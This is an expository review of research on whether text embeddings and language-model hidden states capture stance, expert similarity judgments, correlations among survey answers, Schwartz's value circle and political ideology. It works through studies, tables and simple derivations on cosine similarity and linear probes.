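|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Large | 41.9 | 38.1 | 19.9 |
| Instructor-XL | 53.1 | 45.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 59.7 | 39.7 | 0.7 |

Every claim in this set had arguments on both sides, and the queries asked for each side in turn. An encoder that found the right claim but ignored the requested side would be right half the time. The best of the three encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, almost always found the right claim but chose the requested side only about 60% of the time. On a larger set of 750 claims, 33.5% of Qwen3-Embedding-8B's results were from the wrong side, compared with 35.9% for BGE-Large and 41.1% for Instructor-XL.

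To find out why, Sparacino and colleagues deleted one word of the query at a time and measured how much the similarity scores changed. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, words in the claim accounted for about 75% of the total change and words in the instruction for the rest. Deleting the words that specify a side, such as "supporting" or "attacking", should noticeably raise the scores of arguments from the wrong side, but it raised them by only 0.036 on average.

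Sparacino and colleagues tested whether the failure arises because an encoder turns the query and the argument into lists of numbers separately. They added a reranker, a slower model that reads the two together and reorders the results. The share of results from the wrong side fell only from 39.7% to 38.5%. This suggests that training is at least part of the problem, since rerankers also learn mostly to judge relevance. Retraining the encoder on examples of the right and wrong sides greatly reduced the errors, so the models can learn the distinction.

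Matching an argument to the claim it supports is easier in one respect than predicting who will endorse the argument, because the match doesn't depend on the reader. Two people who accept the same claim may still disagree about which arguments for it are good.

### How experts arrange the same statements

Embeddings can also group statements incorrectly when the statements don't oppose each other. Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, tested this with their Stakeholder Grounding Exercise. In each round, an expert arranges 20 statements on a blank surface, placing those with similar meanings close together. The axes have no labels, so the expert decides which differences matter. A second expert arranges the same statements independently.

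Six experts in Denmark worked with two sets of statements about policy problems, one by technology practitioners on the responsible use of AI and the other by local politicians on the future of welfare. Six other experts, all doctoral students working on AI and society, arranged descriptions of how US federal agencies use AI.

Rystrøm and colleagues then compared the arrangements with embeddings from 32 models. For each set of three statements, they asked which of two statements was closer to the third, and checked how often an expert's arrangement gave the same answer as another expert's or a model's. If $P$ is the proportion of matching answers, their measure of agreement is

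$$\alpha=2P-1$$

The score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. Experts often place two statements at nearly the same distance from a third, so Rystrøm and colleagues calculated the score repeatedly, each time requiring a clearer difference between the two distances, and averaged the results.

The best models agreed with experts less than experts agreed with each other. The gap in $\alpha$ was 0.182 for welfare, 0.269 for responsible AI and 0.161 for the US data. The formula for $\alpha$ doubles differences in $P$, so the gaps in the share of matching answers are half as large. For responsible AI, two experts gave the same answer about 82% of the time, and the best model matched an expert about 69% of the time.

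Unlike an expert, a fixed embedding can't take into account which other statements are being arranged, but this explains only part of the gap. Rystrøm and colleagues built a single map from all the experts' arrangements, with one fixed position per statement, and it agreed with the experts much better than the best model did. The map had an advantage because it used the experts' own judgments, but it shows that fixed positions could do better than the models' did.

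Many of the models' errors came from missing background knowledge. One Danish statement was a complaint that central regulation leaves municipalities too little freedom. The experts placed it near a complaint that revising the Budget Law takes too long, because they knew this law is one of the central rules restricting municipalities. The best model placed it nearer to a statement about social inequality and polarization. On responsible AI, the experts separated deliberate manipulation, historical bias and the difficulty of checking facts, because these problems have different causes and call for different policies. The model grouped them as harms from AI.

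These experts judged which statements were similar in meaning, not which ones they endorsed, so they could reasonably have placed a proposal next to its opposite. The exercise therefore shows that embeddings miss some of what specialists mean by similarity, which is a different failure from ignoring stance. The two failures may be related, since someone who resents central regulation probably also dislikes the Budget Law, but testing that would require votes. The panels were also small, and five of the six experts in Denmark worked at the same think tank, so they may think about policy in a way that other specialists don't.

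### Are the hard cases too rare to matter?

People rarely disagree by copying an opponent's sentence and changing two words. Blair and colleagues think hard triplets are uncommon in natural data, although they inferred this from the encoders' scores and did not count the triplets. If wording and stance nearly always go together, an encoder that follows wording could be adequate in practice.

This is a good reason not to treat the 6.3% as an estimate of BGE-large's performance on a real platform. The natural triplets give a better estimate, and BGE-large scored 59.2% on them. That is still a weak result, so cosine similarity would be a poor guide to endorsement even if hard cases never occurred.

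Near-copies may also be more common on deliberation platforms than in ordinary writing. A Polis participant who objects to "the city should fund more bike lanes" can submit "the city should not fund more bike lanes". Participants then vote on both statements, and the software has to treat them as opposites.

Even if such cases are rare overall, they are probably concentrated among certain people. Someone who supports access to abortion as a matter of religious conscience writes in the vocabulary of people who mostly vote the other way, as does a trade unionist who opposes a higher minimum wage out of concern for fellow workers' jobs. Political scientists call such people cross-pressured, because their loyalties pull them toward both sides. A small minority that discusses an issue in the majority's terms is in the same position.

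Average accuracy can hide errors about cross-pressured participants, who write like the people they disagree with. Suppose that 10 of 100 participants are cross-pressured and the other 90 write like the people they agree with. A measure that followed only vocabulary would be right about the 90 and wrong about all of the 10. Its overall accuracy of 90% would be far better than the 65.2% that Sentence-T5-XL averaged on the natural triplets.

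This is an argument about what should happen, and the published results don't break accuracy down in a way that would test it. Researchers could test it with the existing data by picking out the natural triplets in which the lower-rated statement shares more words with the participant's text than the higher-rated one does. The number of such triplets would show how rare the conflict is, and the encoders' accuracy on them would show how much it matters when the votes come from real people. The results would need to be averaged by conversation, because about 93% of the 1.46 million triplets come from the Bowling Green conversation.

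### Where cosine already stands in for agreement

Mistakes about minorities matter most in systems meant to give everyone a voice. In some deliberations, participants propose questions for a panel of experts, and organizers have time for only a few of them. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) audits how well the chosen questions represent the participants. As mentioned earlier, this audit uses similarity as utility, so a participant counts as well served if a chosen question has an embedding close to that of the question they proposed.

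The audit applies an idea from voting theory called justified representation. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) gives a version for choosing opinions by votes. If 100 people vote to select five opinions, any 20 who all approve of the same opinion are a large enough group to deserve representation, so at least one of them must approve of something on the final list. If similarity scores replaced the votes, 20 opponents of a policy could appear to be represented by an opinion in favor of it, because that opinion is about the same policy and uses many of the same words.

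Questions are probably safer to compare this way than opinions. Supporters and opponents of a new power station may be satisfied with the same question about what it will cost. Loaded questions are riskier. "Why is the government hiding the cost?" and "Why do critics exaggerate the cost?" are about the same subject, but few people would want to ask both.

Embeddings also help to fill in votes that people never cast. As Hafid and colleagues explain, each Remesh participant votes on only a few of the other opinions, and the platform estimates the missing votes with a model that combines embeddings with patterns in the existing votes. The platform then selects opinions that opposing groups both approve of. The voting patterns can correct some errors in the embeddings. If the same people keep approving of one statement and rejecting a similarly worded one, the model can learn that the two are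 opposites. It can't learn this about a statement that nobody has voted on yet, so the estimates for new statements depend most heavily on their wording.

Hafid and colleagues avoid the problem in their own method for choosing a varied set of opinions. They ignore the text and treat two opinions as near-duplicates if almost the same people approve of both, so two statements with nearly the same wording but opposite stances are far apart. But the method requires data on whether each participant approves of each opinion, and in the Remesh data the platform estimated most of these approvals.

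## Whether the wording of survey questions predicts how answers go together

Surveys allow a cleaner test than online deliberations because every respondent answers the same questions. Researchers can compare how strongly the answers to any two questions correlate with how close the questions' embeddings are. If embeddings recover the dimensions along which people differ, each person should answer nearby questions similarly, and questions from opposite ends of a dimension should be far apart.

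### The semantic theory of survey response

In 2014, Jan Ketil Arnulf and colleagues proposed the semantic theory of survey response, which holds that the meaning of survey questions largely determines how the answers correlate. As Yanitski and Westbury recount, Arnulf's team measured the similarity of questions in workplace surveys using latent semantic analysis, an early technique that represents each word by the texts in which it occurs. Across three samples, similarity accounted for 47% to 79% of the variance in the correlations between answers.

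Some links between answers are easy to predict from the wording of the questions. Someone who agrees that their manager inspires them will probably also agree that their manager motivates them, because the two statements mean nearly the same thing. We learn little from such links about how people differ. The links that matter most for measuring disagreement are between statements with different meanings.

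The theory also did badly on a personality inventory, where similarity between questions predicted almost nothing about the answers. Arnulf's team suggested that such inventories ask about a wide range of past behavior, so the answers contain information that isn't in the wording.

### A circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values is a harder test because it specifies which values conflict. According to *Whose Values?* (2025), the original theory identified ten values from the answers of 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries, and a later version has 19. The theory arranges the values in a circle. Neighbors such as achievement and power serve compatible goals, so people who care about one tend to care about the other. Opposite values, such as conformity and self-direction, conflict, and people's ratings of them correlate negatively. *Beyond Independent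 Labels* (2026) notes that the circle has broad support across cultures, although a text can also express a compromise between opposing values.

Schwartz's questionnaire contains 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each value. One describes someone who thinks it is important to form their own views. Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, tested whether the circle would appear in embeddings of the descriptions alone:

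- They embedded each item with five encoders, averaging the versions that say "him" and "her".
- They subtracted the average of all 57 embeddings from each one, to remove what the items have in common.
- They averaged the three items for each value and calculated the correlation between every pair of the resulting 19 embeddings.

This gave 171 correlations to compare with those in people's answers from 49 countries. For the best encoder, Linq-Embed-Mistral, the embedding correlations correlated at 0.74 with those in people's answers, and so accounted for 55% of their variance.

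Pellert and colleagues also turned each set of correlations into a flat map, using a method called multidimensional scaling that places similar values close together. As with maps of votes, the direction is arbitrary, so they rotated the embedding map to fit the human one as closely as possible. They then measured congruence, the cosine between the two maps' coordinates, separately for each of the two dimensions:

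| Encoder | First dimension | Second dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| KaLM | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Jina | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| mpnet-personality | 0.53 | 0.26 |

By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.85 to 0.94 indicate fair similarity, and only one of the ten figures reaches that range. The main results are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of five encoders. A researcher with no human data might have picked that encoder, Linq-Embed-Mistral, anyway, because it was the top open model on a standard test of sentence similarity. But the map from Gemini, the top closed model on the same test, matched less well.

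### What subtracting the average does

Raw cosines between sentences are nearly always positive, and the circle requires negative ones. Subtracting the average produces them, but it would do so for any questionnaire. Call the embeddings after subtraction $z_1,\dots,z_n$. They add up to zero, so

$$0=\Big\|\sum_i z_i\Big\|^2=\sum_i\|z_i\|^2+\sum_{i\neq j}z_i\cdot z_j$$

The squared lengths are positive, so the products between different items must add up to a negative number. If every $z_i$ has length 1, the average product is $-1/(n-1)$, which is −0.018 for 57 items and −0.056 for 19 values.

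The effect is clearest with two items. The embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Their average is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Any two different embeddings have a cosine of −1 after their average is subtracted, even if one sentence is a paraphrase of the other.

Negative similarities are therefore not evidence that an encoder detects a conflict between values. Pellert and colleagues also applied the method to three personality questionnaires and found that it greatly widened the range of similarities, by an average of 262% on one of them. But a wider range doesn't show that the similarities became negative for the right pairs.

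The results for values are more convincing because they depend on which pairs turn negative. The general shift toward negative numbers can't explain the correlation of 0.74, since subtracting a constant from every similarity would leave the correlation unchanged. The map also correctly places power roughly opposite universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and self-direction roughly opposite conformity.

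Subtracting the average embedding has a drawback, because it makes the similarity between two items depend on the rest of the questionnaire. If Schwartz had added 20 items about religion, the average would have changed, and so would the similarity between an item about pleasure and an item about power. But the correlation between people's answers to those two items might not have changed.

### How much the match proves

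Schwartz and his colleagues wrote the items to express particular values, so the match may partly reflect how carefully they chose their words. The items for a value are at least as alike in wording as in how people answer them. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the items for one value are with each other, averaged 0.77 for the best encoder's embeddings and 0.70 for people's answers. For the three items about protecting nature, it was 0.92 for the embeddings and 0.83 for the answers.

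The 171 correlations compare different values, so they leave out pairs of items written for the same value. But some of the 19 values are parts of a broader one. For example, three are kinds of universalism, and their items describe related concerns in similar words. Such pairs are easy to predict from their wording, so they probably raise the correlation.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares Schwartz's value questionnaires with texts that nobody wrote to measure a value. The texts are 520 possible replies to real questions and requests for advice. 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking, and the collection's creators linked a reply to a value if people who held the value tended to rate the reply highly. Language models could recognize which value the questionnaire items measure, because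 the wording contains explicit cues. The cues in the replies were much harder for the models to recognize.

This suggests that a value is easy to recognize from wording mainly when the text was written to express it, so Pellert and colleagues' result may not carry over to ordinary writing. But the values do matter to the people involved, since Song and colleagues found that participants' questionnaire answers helped predict which replies they would identify with, even for participants whose data hadn't been used to link the replies to values.

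The encoders may also have seen the questionnaire during training, since it is freely available online. Pellert and colleagues acknowledge this but don't consider it a serious problem, partly because they never told the models that the goal was to reconstruct the circle. But an encoder could have learned which items belong together without being told, if its training text included articles that list the items under the names of their values. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found a similar circle in the internal states of a chat model, which could also have picked up the structure either from ordinary language or from descriptions of Schwartz's theory.

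Finally, the human figures pool data from 49 countries. If two values correlated at 0.4 in half of the countries and −0.4 in the other half, the pooled correlation could be near zero, and an encoder that matched it would be wrong in every country. This problem is much more serious for political attitudes than for Schwartz's values, where it is probably modest because the circle has support across cultures.

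### Opposite statements about the same trait

Schwartz's questionnaire avoids the hardest problem for embeddings because none of its items is the reverse of another. Obeying rules and thinking for yourself are different subjects, so an encoder can separate them without handling negation. Many other questionnaires include reverse-keyed items, such as "I don't talk a lot" for extraversion, where agreement indicates less of the trait.

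Yanitski and Westbury studied a personality questionnaire with 50 items, 18 of them reverse-keyed. They embedded the items with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and compared the cosines with the answers of 874,434 people. Across all 1,225 pairs of items, the cosines correlated with the correlations between answers at 0.46. Grouping the pairs shows where the encoder goes wrong:

| Pair of items | Number of pairs | Average cosine | Average correlation between answers |
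|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same direction | 115 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Same trait, opposite directions | 110 | 0.58 | −0.34 |
| Different traits | 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.02 |

Statements at opposite ends of a trait have a much lower cosine similarity than statements at the same end, so the encoder captures some difference between them. But their similarity is about the same as that of statements about different traits, so cosines alone cannot distinguish an opposing statement from an unrelated one.

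When Yanitski and Westbury grouped the items by the cosines between them, one group consisted of ten reverse-keyed items from four traits, including "I don't talk a lot" and "I am not interested in abstract ideas". All ten describe the absence of something. Grouping the items by people's answers instead sorted all 50 into the five traits that the questionnaire was designed to measure.

Subtracting the average embedding, as Pellert and colleagues did, raised the correlation with people's answers only from 0.46 to 0.49. Multiplying the embeddings of reverse-keyed items by −1, much as researchers reverse the scores on those items, made the correlation slightly worse, at 0.44. Reversing a score changes only the direction of the answer, but reversing an embedding also reverses everything in it that represents the item's subject.

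The best result, 0.56, came from a model trained to read two items together and estimate whether one implies or contradicts the other. It scored "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot" at −1.00. But this model doesn't produce an embedding for each item, so there are no distances to interpret, and researchers have to run it on every pair.

### Single items and whole scales

Another way to improve the match is to train an encoder on people's answers. Yanitski and Westbury describe the work of Björn Hommel and Ruben Arslan, who first trained an encoder to place contradictory sentences far apart and then trained it on correlations between survey items. After adjustment for sampling error, its predictions correlated with the actual correlations at 0.59 for new items and 0.84 for whole scales, which combine several items that measure the same thing. The model still predicted too few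 negative correlations. It predicted that 67% of pairs would correlate positively, but only 59% did.

The difference between 0.59 and 0.84 arises largely because averaging cancels errors. Imagine that the similarity of two items equals the correlation between their answers plus an error from quirks of wording, and that the errors have three times the variance of the correlations. The similarities will then correlate with the answers at

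$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+3}}=0.5$$

If each scale has three items, there are nine pairs of items between any two scales. Averaging nine independent errors divides their variance by nine, so the correlation rises to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+3/9}}\approx 0.87$$

The encoder hasn't improved. In practice, the gain is smaller, because an odd phrase in one item affects all three of its pairs.

This is one reason why Pellert and colleagues' 0.74 looks so much better than Yanitski and Westbury's 0.46, although the questionnaires and encoders also differ. Researchers also need to know which items belong together to calculate scale-level figures. Hommel and Arslan had to know which items were reverse-keyed too, so they could reverse those embeddings before averaging. Nobody has this information about a new set of opinions. A statement on a deliberation platform is a single item, so item-level figures are a better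 guide to how well embeddings would work there.

Training on answers may not carry over to new topics, either. Dirk Wulff and Rui Mata trained an encoder, mpnet-personality, on 200,000 pairs of personality items and the correlations between people's answers to them. They ignored whether the correlations were positive or negative, so the encoder learned how strongly items are related but not whether they are opposed. When Pellert and colleagues tried it on Schwartz's values, it had the lowest average congruence of the five models. It was also one of the smallest, so its size may also have contributed.

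### Issues that go together for social reasons

Answers can go together for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the questions. Yanitski and Westbury cite a study of 145 psychiatric symptoms in which insomnia and physical complaints fell together when symptoms were grouped by people's answers, but not when they were grouped by wording. These symptoms probably occur together, perhaps for bodily reasons, although their descriptions have little in common.

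In politics, such links are often social. Philip Converse used the term "constraint" for the ties among a set of beliefs. According to *Multiway Alignment of Political Attitudes* (2024), researchers usually understand it as how well a person's position on one issue predicts their position on another. Some constraint comes from logic, since someone who wants lower taxes should not also want every tax raised. But people also learn which opinions go together from their families, churches, parties and friends, which can produce links like the earlier example of wages and abortion.

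Answers to questions on different topics can be as strongly correlated as answers to many pairs of similar questions. *Emergence of polarized ideological opinions in multidimensional topic spaces* (2020) lists correlations from a national US election survey. Views on a border wall with Mexico and on which bathrooms transgender people should use had an absolute correlation of 0.45. The figure was only 0.02 for views on the use of military force and on free trade, which both concern relations with other countries.

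*What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) shows that these links differ from place to place, whereas they should be similar everywhere if meaning produced them. The paper combines surveys of 2.13 million people in 155 countries, using questions that appeared in more than one survey to put the answers on common scales. One scale measures views on social issues such as abortion, homosexuality and immigration. Another measures views on economic issues such as taxes, redistribution and welfare.

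The median correlation between social and economic positions was 0.01 across the 96 countries where the two could be compared. The correlation was 0.54 in the United States and 0.48 in Canada, where socially conservative people tend to be on the economic right. In Hungary it was −0.16, so socially conservative people there lean slightly toward the economic left. Measurement error pushes correlations toward zero, but it can't explain why the sign changes between countries.

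How strongly people's answers go together also depends on their interest in politics. Ibrahim and colleagues found ten countries where social and economic views clearly go together. In those countries, the correlation was 0.12 among the third of respondents least interested in politics and 0.28 among the most interested third. In the other countries, the two were unrelated at every level of interest.

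In the wages and abortion example, no single distance between the two questions could be right for both Americans and Hungarians. At best, an encoder's distances reflect how answers go together in the population that wrote much of its training text. Researchers can choose the population by training on people's votes, as some have done with votes in online debates, but the distances then describe those voters.

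### What embeddings of political questions capture

Americans should be a favorable case, since one of their opinions predicts another unusually well and encoders learn from a great deal of American text. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, embedded 84 questions from a large US political survey with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, questions with the same topic label clustered together, and related topics such as gun policy and criminal justice were neighbors. This suited their purpose, which was to sort the questions by topic, but it doesn't show whether the map also reflects which opinions go together.

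In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) compared embeddings of survey statements with people's answers to them. They asked 376 American adults how much they agreed with 64 statements on a wide range of social issues. Many of the strong correlations were between statements on different topics. For example, agreement that the government should prioritize climate change correlated at 0.58 with agreement that more guns are bad for society.

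They then embedded the statements with text-embedding-3-large, a larger model from the same company. The cosine similarity between two statements correlated at 0.33 with the strength of the association between their answers, accounting for about 11% of the variance. The test was lenient because it ignored whether the association was positive or negative. On the same kind of test, the correlation was 0.53 for Yanitski and Westbury's personality items. The comparison is rough because the encoders differ, but a lower correlation for political statements is what we would expect if political opinions depend more than personality does on social links that the wording doesn't reveal.

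The correlation of 0.33 may also overstate how much constraint the embeddings capture. It includes pairs of statements on the same topic and pairs on different topics. An encoder that recognized only topic would therefore score above zero if answers within a topic are more strongly related than answers across topics. A better test would calculate the correlation separately for pairs on different topics.

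Similar wording is still useful for prediction. Ma and Powell trained a statistical model to predict a person's answer to each statement from their answers to three others. The model was right 47.7% of the time when it used the three statements with the most similar wording, and 44.4% of the time when it used the three most strongly correlated statements among those with dissimilar wording. But the dissimilar statements gave better predictions for 24 of the 64 target statements.

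An older study suggests another reason embeddings might miss disagreement. *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?* (Joseph and Morgan, 2020) compared embeddings of single words with survey answers about 57 kinds of people, such as children, judges and thugs. The embeddings matched the surveys best for extreme beliefs and beliefs that most respondents shared. Nearly everyone thinks of thugs as bad, so texts by different writers support the same association. When writers disagree, their texts pull the embedding in different directions, and the result may represent none of their views well.

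### Language models and simpler methods

A chat model can do much better than cosine similarity at predicting how answers go together. Ma and Powell gave GPT-4o a person's answer to one statement and asked it to predict the same person's answer to another, for every pair of statements and all five possible answers. They then calculated the correlations between statements that these predictions implied. These had a correlation of 0.77 with the real ones, signs included, and 0.72 for pairs of statements with a cosine below 0.20. GPT-4o exaggerated, often treating opinions as almost perfectly correlated.

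The text that language models learn from must therefore contain a good deal of information about which American opinions go together. The cosine similarity between embeddings is a poor way to get at this information, though the embeddings could still contain it in a form that has little effect on the cosine.

Chat models also seem to rely on constraint. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that language models were right more than 60% of the time about attitudes closely tied to party, such as which party is more competent, and less often about attitudes with weaker ties. Party ties explain only part of this difference, because some of the attitudes the models predicted worst were measured on a scale from 0 to 10, which makes an exact match harder.

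Language models can lose their advantage over simple similarity when a subject is less familiar. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, hid some of the answers in two surveys and had three recent language models fill them in. They compared the models with a method based only on embeddings, which turns each possible answer into a sentence and picks the one closest to an answer the person has already given.

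On one survey, about self-driving cars, all three language models beat the embedding method, whether they were given 20%, 50% or 80% of a person's answers. That survey's data are public. On the other, about light electric vehicles, whose data are not online, no language model clearly beat the embedding method when given 20% of the answers, and only Gemini 3.7 Flash did when given 80%. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest that the models' training data may have included the public data or similar surveys, and that the models may otherwise rely on the wording of the questions. Neither survey was political. People debate taxes and abortion widely online, so models have probably learned more about how those opinions go together, but a new local issue may be more like the electric vehicle survey.

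Methods that ignore the wording are also hard to beat. In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) removed half of the answers to each of 140 US opinion questions, filled them in with different methods, and checked whether the completed data showed the right relationship between each opinion and political ideology. When they removed answers at random, a standard statistical method had a median error of 0.038, compared with 0.035 for the language model gpt-oss-120b, which was given the answers of 100 similar respondents. The statistical method's 95% confidence intervals were more accurate, containing the correct value 96% of the time, compared with 91% for the language model's. The statistical method used only respondents' answers and background characteristics, so once some people have answered a question, its wording may add little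 to the information in their answers.

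## What probes for stance, ideology and moral values can read out

GPT-4o predicted how Americans' opinions correlate far better than cosine similarity did, so a model's numbers may contain political information that barely affects the distance between texts. Researchers look for such information with probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions trained to predict something about a text, such as its author's party, from the numbers a model has already assigned to it.

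### How a linear probe works

Take a set of texts, the list of numbers $x_i$ that a model assigns to each one, and a label $y_i$ for each one, such as the author's DW-NOMINATE score. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so its prediction is $\theta\cdot x_i$. Ridge regression, a common way to choose the weights, makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$\sum_i(y_i-\theta\cdot x_i)^2+\lambda\|\theta\|^2$$

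The first term penalizes wrong predictions. The second penalizes large weights, so that the probe relies less on chance patterns in the sample. For labels with two values, researchers usually use logistic regression, which turns $\theta\cdot x_i$ into a probability. In both cases the weights define a direction in the embedding space, and a text's score is its position along that direction.

If the embeddings have more dimensions than there are training texts, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore test the probe on texts left out of training. To measure how well it separates two parties, they usually use the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen Republican text scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

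Probes work on sentence embeddings, but most recent political probes use the hidden states of chat models, which are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a text. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each of which computes 4,096 numbers for every word or word fragment. The model uses these numbers to predict the next word, and information about the writer's politics helps with that. Further training to turn a language model into a sentence encoder could weaken this political information, so results for hidden states may not apply to sentence embeddings.

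### Probes for ideology and party

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three chat models to write a statement by each of 552 US politicians, nearly all of whom served in the 2019–2021 Congress. They recorded the output of each attention head, a small unit that combines information from different words. Llama-2-7b, one of the models, has 1,024 heads. For each head, they trained a ridge regression on half of the politicians to predict DW-NOMINATE scores from the head's output, tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves.

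Predictions from the best single heads had rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.86 with the true scores. Averaging the predictions of the best 32 heads raised the correlation to between 0.86 and 0.89, depending on the model. More flexible, non-linear probes did about equally well, which suggests that the information lies along a direction rather than in a more complicated pattern.

As with the ChatGPT scale, much of this agreement could come from the difference between parties. If two parties of equal size do not overlap in the true order and a scale separates them perfectly, its rank correlation with that order is $0.75+0.25r$, where $r$ is the average rank correlation within the parties. An overall figure of 0.87 therefore implies an $r$ of about 0.48, which would make the scale useful for ranking members of the same party by conservatism. This estimate is rough because Kim and colleagues report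 correlations for the whole group.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B and trained a logistic regression on the hidden states at each layer to predict the author's party. At layer 18, the cross-validated AUC was 0.935, and the average scores of Republican and Democratic tweets were 1.94 standard deviations apart. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. AUC and accuracy are different measures, and the probe had the advantage of learning from labeled tweets, but the hidden states clearly contain more information about party than the model's answers do.

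In the earliest layers, the AUC was as low as 0.53. Tam used the hidden state for the last word or fragment of each tweet, which contains little about the rest of the tweet in those layers. Party is still fairly easy to recognize from word choice in this kind of text, since Wordfish did well on senators' tweets using word counts alone.

### Why distance can miss what a probe finds

A gap of about two standard deviations can have almost no effect on distance. Imagine embeddings with 100 independent coordinates, each of which has a variance of 1 within each party. The parties' averages differ by 2 on one coordinate and are equal on the other 99. If the values follow a normal distribution, a probe that finds the right coordinate has an AUC of

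$$\Phi\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\approx 0.92$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. On each coordinate, the expected squared difference between two people is the sum of their variances plus the square of the gap between their averages. Adding up the coordinates gives

$$\text{same party: }100\times 2=200,\qquad \text{different parties: }99\times 2+(2+2^2)=204$$

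The typical distance is about 14.1 within a party and 14.3 across parties. A random member of a person's own party is closer to them than a random member of the other party only about 55% of the time. The probe succeeds because it ignores 99 coordinates, whereas distance weights every coordinate equally.

Averaging many texts by the same person can make distance more informative. If all the scatter in the example comes from differences between one person's texts, averaging 25 of them divides every variance by 25. The expected squared distances become 8 within a party and 12 across parties.

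A trained probe can also cancel out irrelevant variation that affects distance. When Tam scored tweets along the line from the average Democratic tweet to the average Republican one, the AUC was only 0.715. Tam takes this as evidence that the model represents partisanship in more than one dimension, but a single dimension could produce the same result. Suppose one coordinate records party plus topic, and a second records only topic. The party averages differ only on the first coordinate, so scores along the line between them vary with topic as well as party. A trained probe can subtract the second coordinate from the first, which removes the variation due to topic. If the party averages are 2 apart, and the standard deviation is 3 for topic and 1 for the remaining variation, the subtraction raises the AUC from 0.67 to 0.92.

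### What a probe may use instead of ideology

*Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) notes that researchers who work on text use "ideology" to mean a position in a debate, a place on a political spectrum or party membership. A probe trained on party labels learns whatever predicts party, which includes many things besides political views.

With so many numbers available, a probe might succeed by chance. To check this, Kim and colleagues shuffled the DW-NOMINATE scores among the politicians and retrained the probes. The best correlation fell to about 0.15, which is far below the correlation with the real scores and roughly what chance should produce when someone picks the best of 1,024 heads.

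A more serious problem is that the prompts Kim and colleagues used contain little besides a politician's name, so the probe measures what the model associates with the name, not the politics of anything the person wrote. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment and added a version that asks the model to spell each politician's name backward. The table gives the rank correlation for the best head in each model.

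| Prompt | Llama-2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a statement by a US politician | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| Spell the same politician's name backward | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| Write a statement by a member of the European Parliament | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

Most of the correlation remains when the task has nothing to do with politics. The correlations for the spelling task are close to the 0.75 that a scale could achieve by separating the parties and ordering the members of each at random. The political prompt raises the correlation, but this may only be because the model retrieves more of what it has learned about the person.

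Kim and colleagues also applied their probes, without retraining, to prompts that named 400 US news outlets. The predictions had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' slant, so the probes had learned more than a list of NOMINATE scores. But outlets like Fox News have political reputations too, so this result also depends on names. According to Nourji, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) found that a similar direction helped detect biased text but did not help simulate voting preferences.

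Tam's probe works on tweets instead of names, but it could have learned to recognize who wrote them. Many members of Congress wrote hundreds of tweets each, with recurring references to their state, their committees and their favorite causes. If tweets by the same member are in both the training and the test data, a probe can identify the member and assign the right party without detecting any political view. Keeping all of a member's tweets in the same fold would prevent this. Tam describes fivefold cross-validation but doesn't mention doing so. The probes of Kim and colleagues avoid the problem because no politician was in both the training and the test data.

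A probe can also use topic as a shortcut. Suppose 70% of Republican tweets are about the border and 30% are about voting rights, and the reverse is true for Democrats. A classifier that recognizes only the topic will get the party right 70% of the time. To examine the tweet probe's direction, Tam broke the hidden states down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each state with a few active features from a large set. One of the most influential features responded to Republican attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy. Another responded to Democratic tweets about voting rights. Both features reflect political views, but also what each party prefers to talk about. A better test would measure the AUC separately within each group of tweets about the same bill or event.

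The feature for attacks on the administration also depends on who is in power. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, describes it more specifically as attacks on Joe Biden. The tweets run from September 2016 to February 2023, so for much of that time Donald Trump was president and attacks on the administration came from Democrats. Training on tweets from one presidency and testing on tweets from another would show how much the probe relies on such cues, but none of these studies reports such a test. Nourji obtained correlations of 0.80 to 0.87 for three earlier Congresses, but trained new probes for each.

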